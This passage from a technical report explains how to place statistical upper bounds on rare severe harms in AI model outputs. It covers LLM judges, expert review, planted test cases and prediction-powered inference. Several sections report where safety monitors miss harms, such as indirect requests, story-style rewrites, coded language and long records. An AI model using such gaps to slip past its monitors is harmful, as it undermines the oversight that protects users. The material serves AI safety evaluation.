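The approximation is safe, because −ln(1 − x) is never smaller than x and the exact bound is therefore never higher than this one.

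For a bound of 1 in 10,000, both shares must be at most 1 in 30,000. With a flag rate of 1%, experts must review about 300 flagged and 29,700 unflagged outputs, or 30,000 in total, the same number as without a judge. A random sample of 30,000 outputs would contain about 300 flagged ones anyway, so using the judge only makes that split exact.

Other splits can be much worse. If experts read 15,000 outputs from each group, the bound is about 1 in 5,000, because each unflagged review represents twice as many outputs. Reading more flagged outputs on top of the 29,700 unflagged ones does not help. If experts read all 100,089 flagged outputs in the example, they would find 90 harms, and the bound would be about 1 in 9,200 after almost 130,000 reviews. Later evidence about the judge's sensitivity could make extra flagged reviews worthwhile, but without it the unflagged outputs determine the bound.

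### Why the joint bound is valid

The argument goes back to a 1957 paper by Robert Buehler. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, sets out a general version for engineers who test the parts of a system but not the whole. Applied to expert reviews, it has three steps:

1. Before the review, rank all possible results from most to least reassuring. A clean result comes first.
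2. For the result that occurs, consider every combination of p and m that would give a result at least that reassuring more than 5% of the time.
3. Report the highest harm rate among those combinations.

The bound can fall below the true rate only if step 2 leaves out the true p and m. Step 2 leaves them out only when the result is so reassuring that, under those values, the chance of one at least as reassuring was 5% or less. This happens at most 5% of the time. Li also proves that no other valid bound that follows the same ranking can be tighter.

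The more familiar method bounds each group separately and adds the results. To keep the total error at 5%, the company allows 2.5% for each group, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 3.69. After the same 30,000 clean reviews, the flagged part is at most 1.22 in 10,000 and the unflagged part at most 1.23 in 10,000. The sum is about 2.5 in 10,000, or 1 in 4,100. With this split between the groups, a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 74,000 reviews.

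Separate bounds are looser than necessary here because they combine the worst cases for both groups. If precision were 1.2%, experts would probably have found harm among the 300 flagged outputs, and if m were 1.2 in 10,000, they would probably have found some among the 29,700 unflagged ones. Finding none in either group would be very unlikely if both were that high. Li gives the example of a system that works only if both of its components do. One component passed all six of its tests and the other passed all eight. At 90% confidence, the lower limit on the system's reliability is 41.7% with separate bounds and 68.1% with a joint bound.

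### How many reviews each target takes

The next table uses the example's flag rate of 1% and divides the reviews between flagged and unflagged outputs in proportion to the number of each. The last column gives the chance that experts find no harms in the reviewed outputs, given the example model's true harm rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Target bound | Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Bound if experts find one harm | Total reviews if the plan allows one harm | Chance of a clean result |
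|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2,970 | 1 in 630 | 4,740 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 29,700 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 297,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 474,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 30,000 | 2,970,000 | 1 in 630,000 | 4.74 million | Almost none |

The last row is a target that the example's model does not meet, so it should fail.

The figures for one harm come from ranking results by the total number of harms found. In a proportional sample, every review represents the same share of outputs, so a harm counts the same whether or not it was flagged. Flagged outputs are more likely to be harmful than unflagged ones, but the average chance of harm across the sample still equals θ. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) addresses this problem of bounding the average chance across trials with unequal chances.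 The one-harm bound is 4.74/n, the same as for a simple random sample.

In an uneven sample, the company must decide how a flagged harm ranks against an unflagged one that represents more outputs. Ranking results by an approximate upper bound works better than ranking them by the estimated rate. *Letter to the Editor* (2012), a comment on statistical methods for comparing two proportions, notes that ranking by the estimated rate usually gives wider bounds than necessary in large samples. The company must choose the ranking before it sees the results.

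The company must also decide in advance how many outputs experts will read. Suppose experts find one harm in 30,000 reviews, and the company then orders another 17,400 to reach the 47,400 in the table. If they find no harm in those, it claims that the harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. At a true rate just above 1 in 10,000, the company would make this false claim about 7.6% of the time, not 5%, because it can pass at either 30,000 or 47,400 reviews. Planning for 47,400 reviews from the start avoids this problem and raises the example model's chance of passing from 74% to 92%.

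Could experts reach the target with fewer reviews by choosing more cleverly which unflagged outputs to read? Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the possible saving is limited. Suppose there are N₀ unflagged outputs, and a company wants to show that fewer than M of them are harmful. Let δ be the allowed chance of a false claim and β the chance that the company fails to make the claim even if no unflagged output is harmful. Then experts must on average read at least

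(1 − β − δ) × N₀/M

unflagged outputs when none are harmful. This holds even if they choose each output in light of what they have already read, and even if they also read every flag. In the example, M is 1,000 for a target of 1 in 10,000. With δ at 5% and β at zero, the minimum is about 9,400 reviews, roughly a third of what simple random sampling takes. The proof does not show that any method actually gets down to 9,400, and the limit applies only if the company has no other evidence about where harms are.

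Experts can review fewer outputs if the company limits its claim to the 10 million outputs the model has already produced, because each output they read is one fewer that could contain an undiscovered harm. This makes almost no difference at 30,000 reviews, but for a target of 1 in 1 million it reduces the number of reviews from 3 million to about 2.4 million. The reduction doesn't apply to a claim about future outputs.

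### Fifty reviews per benchmark

Evaluators have used this two-group design on a much smaller scale. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners that look for flaws in tests by reading transcripts of AI agents taking them. The flaws were answers the agent could find without doing the task, tasks it could pass by guessing, unclear instructions about answer format, and broken tools. For each test, the team aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts.

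Such a sample would support only a very weak upper bound on the rate of a rare harm. If a scanner flags 1% of transcripts and reviewers find no harm in 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones, the bound is about 11%. Finding no harm in 50 randomly chosen transcripts would give a bound of 5.8%. But Mohl and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the scanners' sensitivity, and reading extra flagged transcripts helps with that because reviewers find more real flaws among them.

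Even so, they found too few. They had calculated that about 100 verified flaws would give a usable estimate of sensitivity, to within about 8.5 percentage points if the true figure was 85%. In 742 reviews, people verified between 10 and 62 flaws of each kind. The table gives the results for the scanner that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Kind of flaw | Transcripts scanned | Transcripts reviewed | Verified flaws | Of which the scanner flagged | Estimated sensitivity (95% interval) |
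|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 1,081 | 333 | 62 | 52 (84%) | 70% (58% to 84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 895 | 163 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 25% (13% to 51%) |
| Open to guessing | 256 | 79 | 19 | 18 (95%) | 93% (80% to 100%) |
| Broken tools | 895 | 167 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 74% (42% to 100%) |

The last two columns differ because the team read a smaller share of the unflagged transcripts, so each flaw found there represents more transcripts. For unclear answer formats, the scanner caught 14 of the 20 verified flaws, but each of the six it missed represents, on average, about seven times as many transcripts as each one it caught. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 25%, not the 70% that the raw counts suggest.

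These flaws were also far more common than severe harm. Mohl and colleagues note that if 10% of transcripts contain a flaw, finding 100 flaws in a random sample means reading about 1,000 transcripts. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, finding 100 cases would mean reading about 10 million outputs, which is all the outputs in the invented example.

### How lawyers check discarded documents

Lawyers have a similar problem when a lawsuit obliges one side to hand over its relevant documents. There may be millions of files, so they use search terms or a trained classifier to discard most of them. The other side then wants to know what was discarded. To find out, people read a random sample of the discarded documents, which is called an elusion test. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and it corresponds to the missed-harm share m.

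Courts sometimes order these tests. In a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan, a court ordered Deal Genius in 2023 to redo its searches and then test the documents that its search terms had not matched, according to the decision on FindLaw. The decision, which the law firm Sidley quotes, defines the "null set" of discarded documents to include those that matched a search term but were then rejected by a human reviewer. The test can therefore reveal mistakes by the reviewers as well as by the search terms. An AI company could do the same by having a second group of experts review some of the flagged outputs that the first group cleared.

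The sample sizes used in legal practice are too small for rare severe harm. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is 2,000 times the harm rate in the invented example. If experts find no severe harm in 2,399 unflagged outputs, the upper bound on m is 1 in 800, which is much lower than the 2-point margin but still far above 1 in 10,000.

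A low elusion rate also does not show that the search found most of the relevant documents. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items, so the search may have missed half of the relevant items. In the invented example, an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on m allows for 990 missed harms. The judge found 90, so its sensitivity could be as low as 8%. This matters to a company that relies on the judge to block harmful outputs, but it does not weaken the bound on the overall harm rate.

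Lawyers have also made the test less reliable by repeating it until they pass. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common routine in which a team samples the discarded documents and stops if it finds nothing relevant. If it finds something, it uses the sample to retrain the classifier, continues the review and later tests again. Each test may have only a 5% chance of wrongly passing, but the chance of at least one wrong pass grows with every repeat. If an AI company drew fresh samples until one was clean, a model whose true harm rate stayed at the level each test is meant to rule out would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

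Retraining between attempts doesn't remove the problem unless it lowers the harm rate. Retraining the judge changes which outputs it flags, but not how many outputs are harmful. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the filter to be final before anyone looks at the audit results. If a company changes its judge because of what experts found, it needs new reviews to test the new judge and a plan that keeps the total error across all attempts within 5%.

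### When experts call harmless outputs harmful

The review numbers above assume that experts never make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly calls 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs harmful. In 29,700 unflagged reviews, that produces about 30 false finds, compared with an average of 0.03 real harms in the example. If the company counted 30 finds in 30,000 reviews as real harms, its upper bound would be about 1 in 740. To have a 95% chance of no false finds, the reviewer could make this mistake no more than once in about 585,000 outputs.

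To correct the false finds, a second expert can check all 30, which adds only 0.1% to the work. If the second expert also errs on one in 1,000 harmless outputs, independently of the first, there is only a 3% chance that any false find remains. But two experts will often misjudge the same borderline chemistry answer. If the second expert repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 15 false finds remain, and a panel has to settle them by discussion. Mohl and colleagues handled ambiguous transcripts this way, and their sample-size calculations assume that such checks remove every false positive.

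Research on legal review suggests that a false-find rate of 1 in 1,000 could be optimistic. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyse a comparison in which junior lawyers and a senior expert judged the same documents from US opioid litigation. The expert read 1,000 and found 73 relevant. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers accepted. These figures imply that the junior lawyers accepted about 75 of the 927 documents the expert rejected, or 8%.

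Cormack and Grossman measure agreement as the number of documents that both reviewers accept, divided by the number that at least one accepts. In earlier studies, this figure was between 0.16 and 0.35 for pairs of professional reviewers, and between 0.60 and 0.81 when one expert judged the same documents twice. Severe harm should be easier to recognise than legal relevance, so AI safety experts may agree more often. But some disagreement will come from different ideas of what counts as severe, and a second opinion can't settle that unless the company has written down a definition. The company has to do this before the review and keep the definition unchanged, because otherwise it could narrow the definition afterwards to exclude an unwelcome find.

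### When experts miss real harms

Rechecking only the outputs that the first expert judged harmful cannot catch harms that the expert passed as harmless, because nobody looks at those outputs again. Reviewing only flagged outputs misses harms among the unflagged ones in the same way.

If experts recognise a share s of the severe harms they read, the upper bound after a clean review rises to

θ ≤ (3/s) × the larger of f/n₁ and (1 − f)/n₀

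Mohl and colleagues use this adjustment when planning, with a cautious guess of 80% for human reviewers. At that level, 30,000 clean reviews support a bound of 1 in 8,000, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 37,500. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also extend one of their bounds to imperfect reviewers, but only if the company knows a minimum value for s.

If the company knows s, the share of harms that an expert recognises, reading new outputs always lowers the bound more than having a second expert reread the same ones. Suppose each expert recognises 80% of harms and their mistakes are independent. At least one of two experts will then recognise 96% of harms, so reading 30,000 outputs twice gives a bound of 1 in 9,600. The same 60,000 readings would give a bound of 1 in 16,000 if each expert read different outputs. In general, two readings of one output catch a harm in it with probability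 2s − s², while single readings of two outputs catch, on average, 2s times as many harms as a perfect reader would find in one output.

The company can't estimate s from a double review in which neither expert finds a harm. To estimate how often experts miss harms, the company needs harms that at least one expert recognised, and the 30,000 outputs in the example contain only 0.3 harms on average. The company could instead test the experts on known harmful outputs mixed in with the rest, as it can test the judge.

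The rule for settling disagreements between experts also affects the bound. If the company counts an output as harmful only when two experts independently agree, it removes most false finds but also loses real ones. If each expert recognises 80% of harms, both would recognise only 64%, and the bound after 30,000 clean reviews would rise to 1 in 6,400. A safer rule is for a panel to reject a find only if it can explain why the output is harmless.

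Experts are probably also worse at recognising harm in the unflagged group, where it matters most. The judge missed the harms in that group, and whatever hid them from the judge, such as coded language or an unfamiliar chemical route, may also hide them from people. Reviewers' expectations could make this worse. According to ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal evidence, one source of error in legal checks is bias among reviewers who know that every document before them was originally rejected. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, the reviewers of the final test set could see the scanners' conclusions.

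A company can reduce this bias by mixing the 300 flagged outputs with the 29,700 unflagged ones and hiding the judge's labels. These steps won't help experts recognise a kind of harm that none of them knows about. If experts recognise 90% of the harms among flagged outputs but only 50% among unflagged ones, and they find no harm in all 30,000 outputs, the bound is 1 in 5,000. It would be the same if they recognised only 50% in both groups.

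## Can planted harmful cases replace reviews of unflagged outputs?

Almost all of the 30,000 reviews needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 go to unflagged outputs, because experts can't learn what the judge misses by reading only flagged ones. A company can test for misses more cheaply by giving the judge known harmful outputs and counting how many it flags. If the judge catches 90 of 100 planted cases, it presumably catches about 90% of the harms in real traffic.

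### The shortcut

Flagged harms make up a share θ × Se of all outputs. As before, they also make up a share f × precision. Setting the two equal and dividing by the sensitivity gives

θ = f × precision / Se

In the invented example, this is 1.00089% × 0.0899% / 0.9, or 1 in 100,000. For an upper bound, the company uses an upper limit on precision and a lower limit on sensitivity, and allows each a 2.5% chance of error. (With precision set to 100%, the result is the f/Se ceiling.)

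Suppose experts read 300 randomly chosen flags and find no severe harm. Precision is then at most 1.22%. If the judge catches 90 of 100 planted cases, its sensitivity is at least 82.4%. The bound is

1.00089% × 1.22% / 82.4% = about 1.5 in 10,000, or 1 in 6,700

This takes 400 expert judgements, 300 on the flagged outputs and 100 to confirm that the planted cases are harmful. Without planted cases, experts would have to read about 20,000 random outputs and find no harm in any of them.

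With the example model, experts would find no harm in the 300 flag reviews 76% of the time. If they found one, the bound would rise to about 1 in 4,500. Planted cases also make it worthwhile to read more flags. If experts read all 100,089 flags and found the 90 harms, the bound would be roughly 1 in 74,000. Without evidence about sensitivity, reading the same flags plus 29,700 unflagged outputs gave a bound of only 1 in 9,200.

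The formula still doesn't need the judge's specificity. This is a considerable advantage because false alarm rates measured on artificial test data can be very misleading. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a detector setting that flagged 9% of synthetic harmless conversations but 91% of real ones.

### What the company has to assume

Using planted cases instead of reviewing unflagged outputs depends on the judge catching natural harms, meaning those that arise in real use, at the same rate as planted ones. Harmful cases can be far more common in the test than in traffic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains that a correction based on sensitivity and specificity still works when the mix of cases differs, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings.

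If the judge treats them differently, the shortcut estimates

θ × (sensitivity to natural harms) / (sensitivity to planted harms)

If a judge catches 90% of planted harms but only 10% of natural ones, using the planted cases to estimate its sensitivity makes the harm rate look nine times too low. If 300 flagged outputs contain no harm and the judge's sensitivity to natural harms is 10%, the defensible upper bound is 1.2 in 1,000 rather than 1.5 in 10,000.

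Reviewing flagged outputs would often fail to expose the mistake. If 5 in 10,000 outputs were severely harmful and the judge caught a tenth of them, about 0.5% of its flags would be correct. Experts who reviewed 300 flagged outputs would find no severe harm 22% of the time, and the company would then report a bound less than a third of the true rate.

Planting more cases doesn't show whether the judge catches real harmful outputs as often as planted ones. If the judge caught 900 of 1,000 planted cases instead of 90 of 100, the bound would improve slightly, from 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 7,200, but it would still assume that the two catch rates match. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* notes that a larger calibration sample would likewise narrow its interval without showing that the judge behaves the same way on the target data.

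### What it costs to check

The company could check the assumption by having experts read random unflagged outputs. If they read n₀ and find no harm, missed harms could still make up about 3(1 − f)/n₀ of all outputs. To keep that below the claimed bound B, the company needs

n₀ ≥ 3(1 − f)/B

For B = 1.5 in 10,000, that is about 20,000 unflagged outputs, roughly as many as the shortcut saved experts from reading. Once experts have read them, the joint bound on flagged and unflagged outputs supports the claim without the planted cases.

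Reviewing fewer unflagged outputs supports a weaker claim. If experts read 2,700 of them and find no harms, the bound without any assumption about sensitivity is 1.1 in 1,000, only slightly lower than the bound for a judge that catches a tenth of harms. Measuring the judge's sensitivity to naturally occurring harms would take much longer, because only about 1 in 990,000 unflagged outputs in the example is a missed harm.

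*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends using a judge's calibration only if a test shows that it holds on the new data. This is sensible when the outcome is common, but when the harm is rare, the test takes most of the effort.

Researchers often don't review unflagged outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that safety judges can fall to near chance when the attack, the model or the topic changes. But people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget. We therefore can't tell from the study how many harms that other judge missed. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for psychological risks in chatbot conversations, has the same limitation on its real-world data. It acknowledges that it can't estimate sensitivity or prevalence there.

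### Do judges catch natural harms as often?

Medical researchers have long distrusted sensitivity figures from specially selected patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when a study recruits patients separately from healthy people, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, a problem called spectrum bias. The article cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs overstated diagnostic performance threefold, though that figure covers more than sensitivity. Researchers sometimes have no alternative. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) report in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that they had to recruit cases separately to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school, because prevalence was very low.

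Natural harms from a language model may be even less typical, because the model's safety training has already filtered them. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness each. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne also tested four AI guards that read requests, each set to flag 1% of ordinary requests. The guards caught most of the blunt requests but missed many of the indirect ones that the model answered. Combining guards hardly helped, because they tended to miss the same requests.

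A company that plants blunt cases would therefore test its judge mainly on harms that the model seldom produces. However, Karne's guards saw only the request, and a judge that reads the model's output may do better because it sees the harmful content itself.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 outputs, half of them harmful, that an AI model had rewritten in new styles. People who labelled the rewritten versions almost always agreed with the original labels. When the outputs read like stories, three of the judges missed more harm and the fourth missed slightly less. The smallest of those three increases, from 2% to 12%, amounts to only five of the 50 harmful outputs. Rewriting the outputs as bullet points made little difference to any of the judges.

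The length of the record being judged may also affect a judge's accuracy. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised most successes in short records of the agents' work but fewer than half in long ones. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution against concluding from it that length alone caused the drop. The judges were also assessing task success rather than harm.

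Artificial cases can also be harder to detect than natural ones. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports that one guard labeled 14% of self-harm queries written by people as safe, compared with 56% of queries from a synthetic method designed to produce difficult cases.

The next table shows how far the shortcut would be wrong if a company planted the first kind of case and natural harms resembled the second:

| Source | First kind, then second kind | Sensitivity, first kind | Sensitivity, second kind | Error in the bound |
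|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Blunt requests, then indirect ones the model answered | 76% to 99% | 4% to 55% | From 1.4 to more than 20 times too low |
| Eiras and colleagues | Original outputs, then the same outputs as stories | 50% to 98% | 30% to 98% | Up to 1.7 times too low |
| Ameur and colleagues | Short agent records, then long ones | 84% to 88% | 18% to 48% | 1.8 to 4.6 times too low |
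| *NodeSyn* | Difficult synthetic queries, then queries written by people | 44% | 86% | About 2 times too high |

None of these studies measures sensitivity to severe harms drawn at random from real traffic. The nearest equivalent is *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which studies hate speech on Twitter, a harm common enough to measure. People labelled 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day, of which 0.7% were hateful on average. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets that the best public detector ranked highest, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. This is less than half the sensitivity in the invented example, at the same flag rate.

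The same kinds of detector had an average precision of 87% on tests written by researchers and 9% on the random tweets. Average precision combines precision and sensitivity across all thresholds. Some of the drop is due to hate being rarer in the random sample, so it overstates the loss of sensitivity. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may be better. But Tonneau and colleagues also found a cause that a better model would not necessarily remove. Political hate was common in real tweets, scarce in the research datasets and overrepresented among the tweets that detectors missed.

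### A mental-health chatbot

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used the shortcut on real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, to estimate how often a user showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm and received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

An AI judge screened 20,000 conversations, and clinicians read those the judge flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had not. They found three failures. Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's labels. Six contained signs of risk, and the judge had flagged all six, so its sensitivity was between 54% and 100%. Dividing the three failures by this sensitivity range gives 3 to 5.5 failures, or 0.015% to 0.028% of the 20,000 conversations.

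This sensitivity comes from natural cases, which are better evidence than planted ones. But the range describes only the 20,000 sampled conversations. To make a claim about Ash's conversations in general, the company would also have to allow for chance variation in the count of three, which raises the upper end to about 0.08%.

A more serious problem is that Ash provided crisis resources in all six conversations. The judge's record on cases that Ash handled correctly may not apply to those it handled badly, because whatever hid the risk from Ash could also hide it from the judge. Karne's results give some reason to worry about this. Without an assumption about the judge, the 600 random conversations, which contained no failures, support an upper bound of 0.50%, 18 times the top of the range from the shortcut. Stamatis and colleagues report both figures and acknowledge that their random sample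 could have missed rare kinds of failure.

### Better planted cases

A company can make the assumption more plausible by planting cases in many languages, styles, lengths and subjects. It should then report the judge's sensitivity to each kind, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a company plants ten cases of each of ten kinds and the judge catches 90 of the 100, the judge may have missed all ten cases of one kind. If most natural harms are of that kind, the judge would miss most of them. A cautious company would use the lowest sensitivity among the kinds, with an allowance for the small number of cases in each.

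Covering every kind takes many cases. In a simulated test, Ameur and colleagues divided agents' work into 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use. They counted a combination as covered if the calibration data included at least five successes and five failures from it. The covered combinations made up 21% of the agents' work with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800.

Ameur and colleagues also show that if some kinds have no calibration data, the upper bound rises by their full share, because without further assumptions everything of those kinds could be positive. If 1% of a company's outputs are in languages for which it planted no cases, its upper bound on severe harm exceeds 1%, however well the judge does in other languages.

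The planted cases also have to be realistic. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of guardrails for patients' search queries at a Czech cancer centre, had so few real queries at the highest severity levels that 97% of one high-severity group was synthetic. It describes performance on real high-risk queries as the least certain part of its results. One could check realism by asking another AI model to pick out the artificial example from a pair, as a prompt in *Fence* (2026) does. But that prompt pairs harmless real text with harmful synthetic text, so a model can succeed by spotting the harm. A fair test would compare planted harms with natural ones, which the company lacks.

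User reports and incident investigations can supply a few natural harms. If the judge catches all 20 harms from such sources, the lower limit on its sensitivity to harms of that kind is 83%, about the same as from catching 90 of 100 planted cases. The company must leave out incidents it discovered through the judge, since the judge caught all of those. Even then, the sample won't be representative. A user who wanted instructions for a weapon and got them is unlikely to complain, and the harms people do report are probably the more obvious ones. Some natural harms are also too idiosyncratic for anyone to plant. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and when the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier missed it, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly.

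### Publishing the bound for each sensitivity

If the company can't establish the judge's sensitivity to naturally occurring harms, it can publish a curve showing the bound for a range of sensitivities and let readers choose which value to use. Ameur and colleagues suggest this kind of curve for a related problem, where evaluators can't justify a limit on how closely several judges' errors are related. They recommend random human audits wherever there is a budget for them.

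The next table assumes that experts have read 300 flags and found no harm:

| Judge's sensitivity to natural harms | Upper bound on severe harm rate | Random outputs to read for the same bound, if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 8,200 | 24,500 |
| 82% | 1 in 6,700 | 20,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 4,100 | 12,300 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 820 | 2,500 |
| 4% | 1 in 330 | 1,000 |

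The company can also work backward through the table and state the sensitivity that its claim requires. After 300 clean flag reviews, a claim of 1 in 1,000 holds if the judge catches at least 12% of natural harms. Only one of the judges and guards in the comparison above fell below that level. A claim of 1 in 6,700 requires 82%, and most of them fell short on the harder cases. The shortcut is therefore much safer for the modest claim, but reading 3,000 random outputs could support that claim without it.

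## Can better sampling or statistical correction reduce the reviews?

Planted cases save reviews only if the judge catches natural harms as often as planted ones. Several statistical methods avoid that assumption by combining a small random sample of expert labels with millions of judge labels. These methods can match the precision of a much larger expert sample when failures are common, but they save almost no reviews when only 1 output in 100,000 is severely harmful.

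### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The judge labels every output, and experts label a random sample of them. The company then corrects the judge's overall flag rate by the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's labels in the sample:

θ̂ = flag rate on all outputs + (expert harm rate in sample − flag rate in sample)

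Suppose experts in the invented example read 30,000 random outputs and find no severe harm. The judge flags about 300 of them, or 1%, so the correction subtracts about 1% from the overall flag rate of 1.00089%. The company doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is.

But the number of flags in the sample varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17, which is 0.057% of 30,000 outputs, or 57 times the true harm rate. An estimate from the expert labels alone has a standard error of 1.8 times the true rate. Adding the judge therefore makes the variance about 990 times larger.

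A later version, PPI++, limits the damage by giving the judge a weight, λ:

θ̂ = expert harm rate in sample + λ × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If the company can judge unlimited outputs, the best λ is the judge's precision minus the missed-harm share, or about 0.0009 in the example. Each extra flag then counts as 0.0009 of a harm, because only 1 flag in 1,112 is correct.

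The saving from the tuned version depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for it, which in the symbols used here is

ρ² = (Se + Sp − 1)² × θ(1 − θ) / [f(1 − f)]

When both harms and flags are rare, 1 − θ and 1 − f are close to 1. If specificity is high, Se + Sp − 1 is close to Se. The formula then reduces to Se² × θ/f, and because precision is approximately θ × Se/f,

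ρ² ≈ Se × precision

In the example this is 0.9 × 0.0009, or about 0.0008. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that even with unlimited judge labels, a study still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) human reviews, where n* is the number it would need without a judge. The example judge could therefore reduce 30,000 reviews to no fewer than 29,976.

The next table applies both versions to a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, assuming unlimited judged outputs:

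| Severe harm rate | Reviews saved by the tuned version | Variance of the original version, relative to expert labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.2 times |
| 1% | 42% | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 10 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 990 times |

The stricter judge described earlier, which catches half the harms and flags 1 harmless output in 100,000, does better. A third of its flags are correct, so ρ² is about 0.17 and the tuned version saves about 5,000 of 30,000 reviews.

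Even these savings are in the reviews needed for a precise estimate, not for an upper bound. In the example, experts who read 30,000 random outputs have a 74% chance of finding no harm. The tuned version then sets λ to 0, because the sample shows no relationship between flags and harm, and both the estimate and its estimated variance are zero. A 95% interval based on the usual normal approximation would contain only zero, so it would miss the true rate at least 74% of the time. The company would have to use the rule of three instead.

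The expert labels must also come from the same traffic as the judge labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the traffic. If a company in the example used a labelled set that was half planted harms, the original version of the method would estimate a harm rate of about 5.5%.

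### How far the recent methods have been tested

Most of the methods published in 2025 and 2026 model the judge's errors explicitly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the Rogan–Gladen formula with a Lang–Reiczigel interval. In simulations with 200 calibration labels and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the interval's coverage was close to 95% at every true rate tested, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses, coverage was 95% to 99%.

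The paper also works out when this correction beats spending the same number of labels on a direct estimate. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the judge can label unlimited outputs, the condition for large samples is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, q would have to be about 99.999%. With the example judge and randomly chosen calibration outputs, the corrected estimate has about 1,250 times the variance of an estimate from the expert labels alone.

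In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The company chooses a limit for the harm rate and calculates the flag rate it would expect at that limit. It then subtracts a margin for chance error in the flag count and in the judge's estimated error rates. The model passes if its actual flag rate is lower than the result.

Feng and colleagues' main simulation uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Across their experiments, the test kept the chance of passing an unsafe model at about the intended 5%. In the abstract, they claim this control for samples of any finite size, but their theorem includes an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled failures. In the invented example, 30,000 random outputs contain 0.3 severe harms on average, so this term would not be small. They acknowledge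 that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

The test would also rarely pass a safe model. Suppose the company knows that its judge's sensitivity is 90%, sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 and has experts label 30,000 random outputs to estimate the false-positive rate. The example model would pass about 7% of the time, although its true harm rate is a tenth of the limit. If the company ignored the judge and required only that experts find no harm in the same 30,000 outputs, the model would pass 74% of the time.

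Shen and colleagues estimate the harm rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the labels most likely. They restrict the judge's error rates to ranges that the human labels support, which adds some bias but reduces chance variation. On real datasets, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Dividing outputs into groups by the judge's confidence raised the largest reduction to about 30%.

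The lowest rate they tested is 1%, and the method did badly at that rate. With 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a judge that was right 99% of the time, the average estimate was 1.8% and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 7.7 percentage points. Averaging the 100 human labels alone would have had a typical error of 1 point. An estimate can't be more than 1 point too low when the true rate is 1%, so some of the simulated estimates must have been more than 20 points too high. At a true rate of 2%, the method was slightly better than human labels alone.

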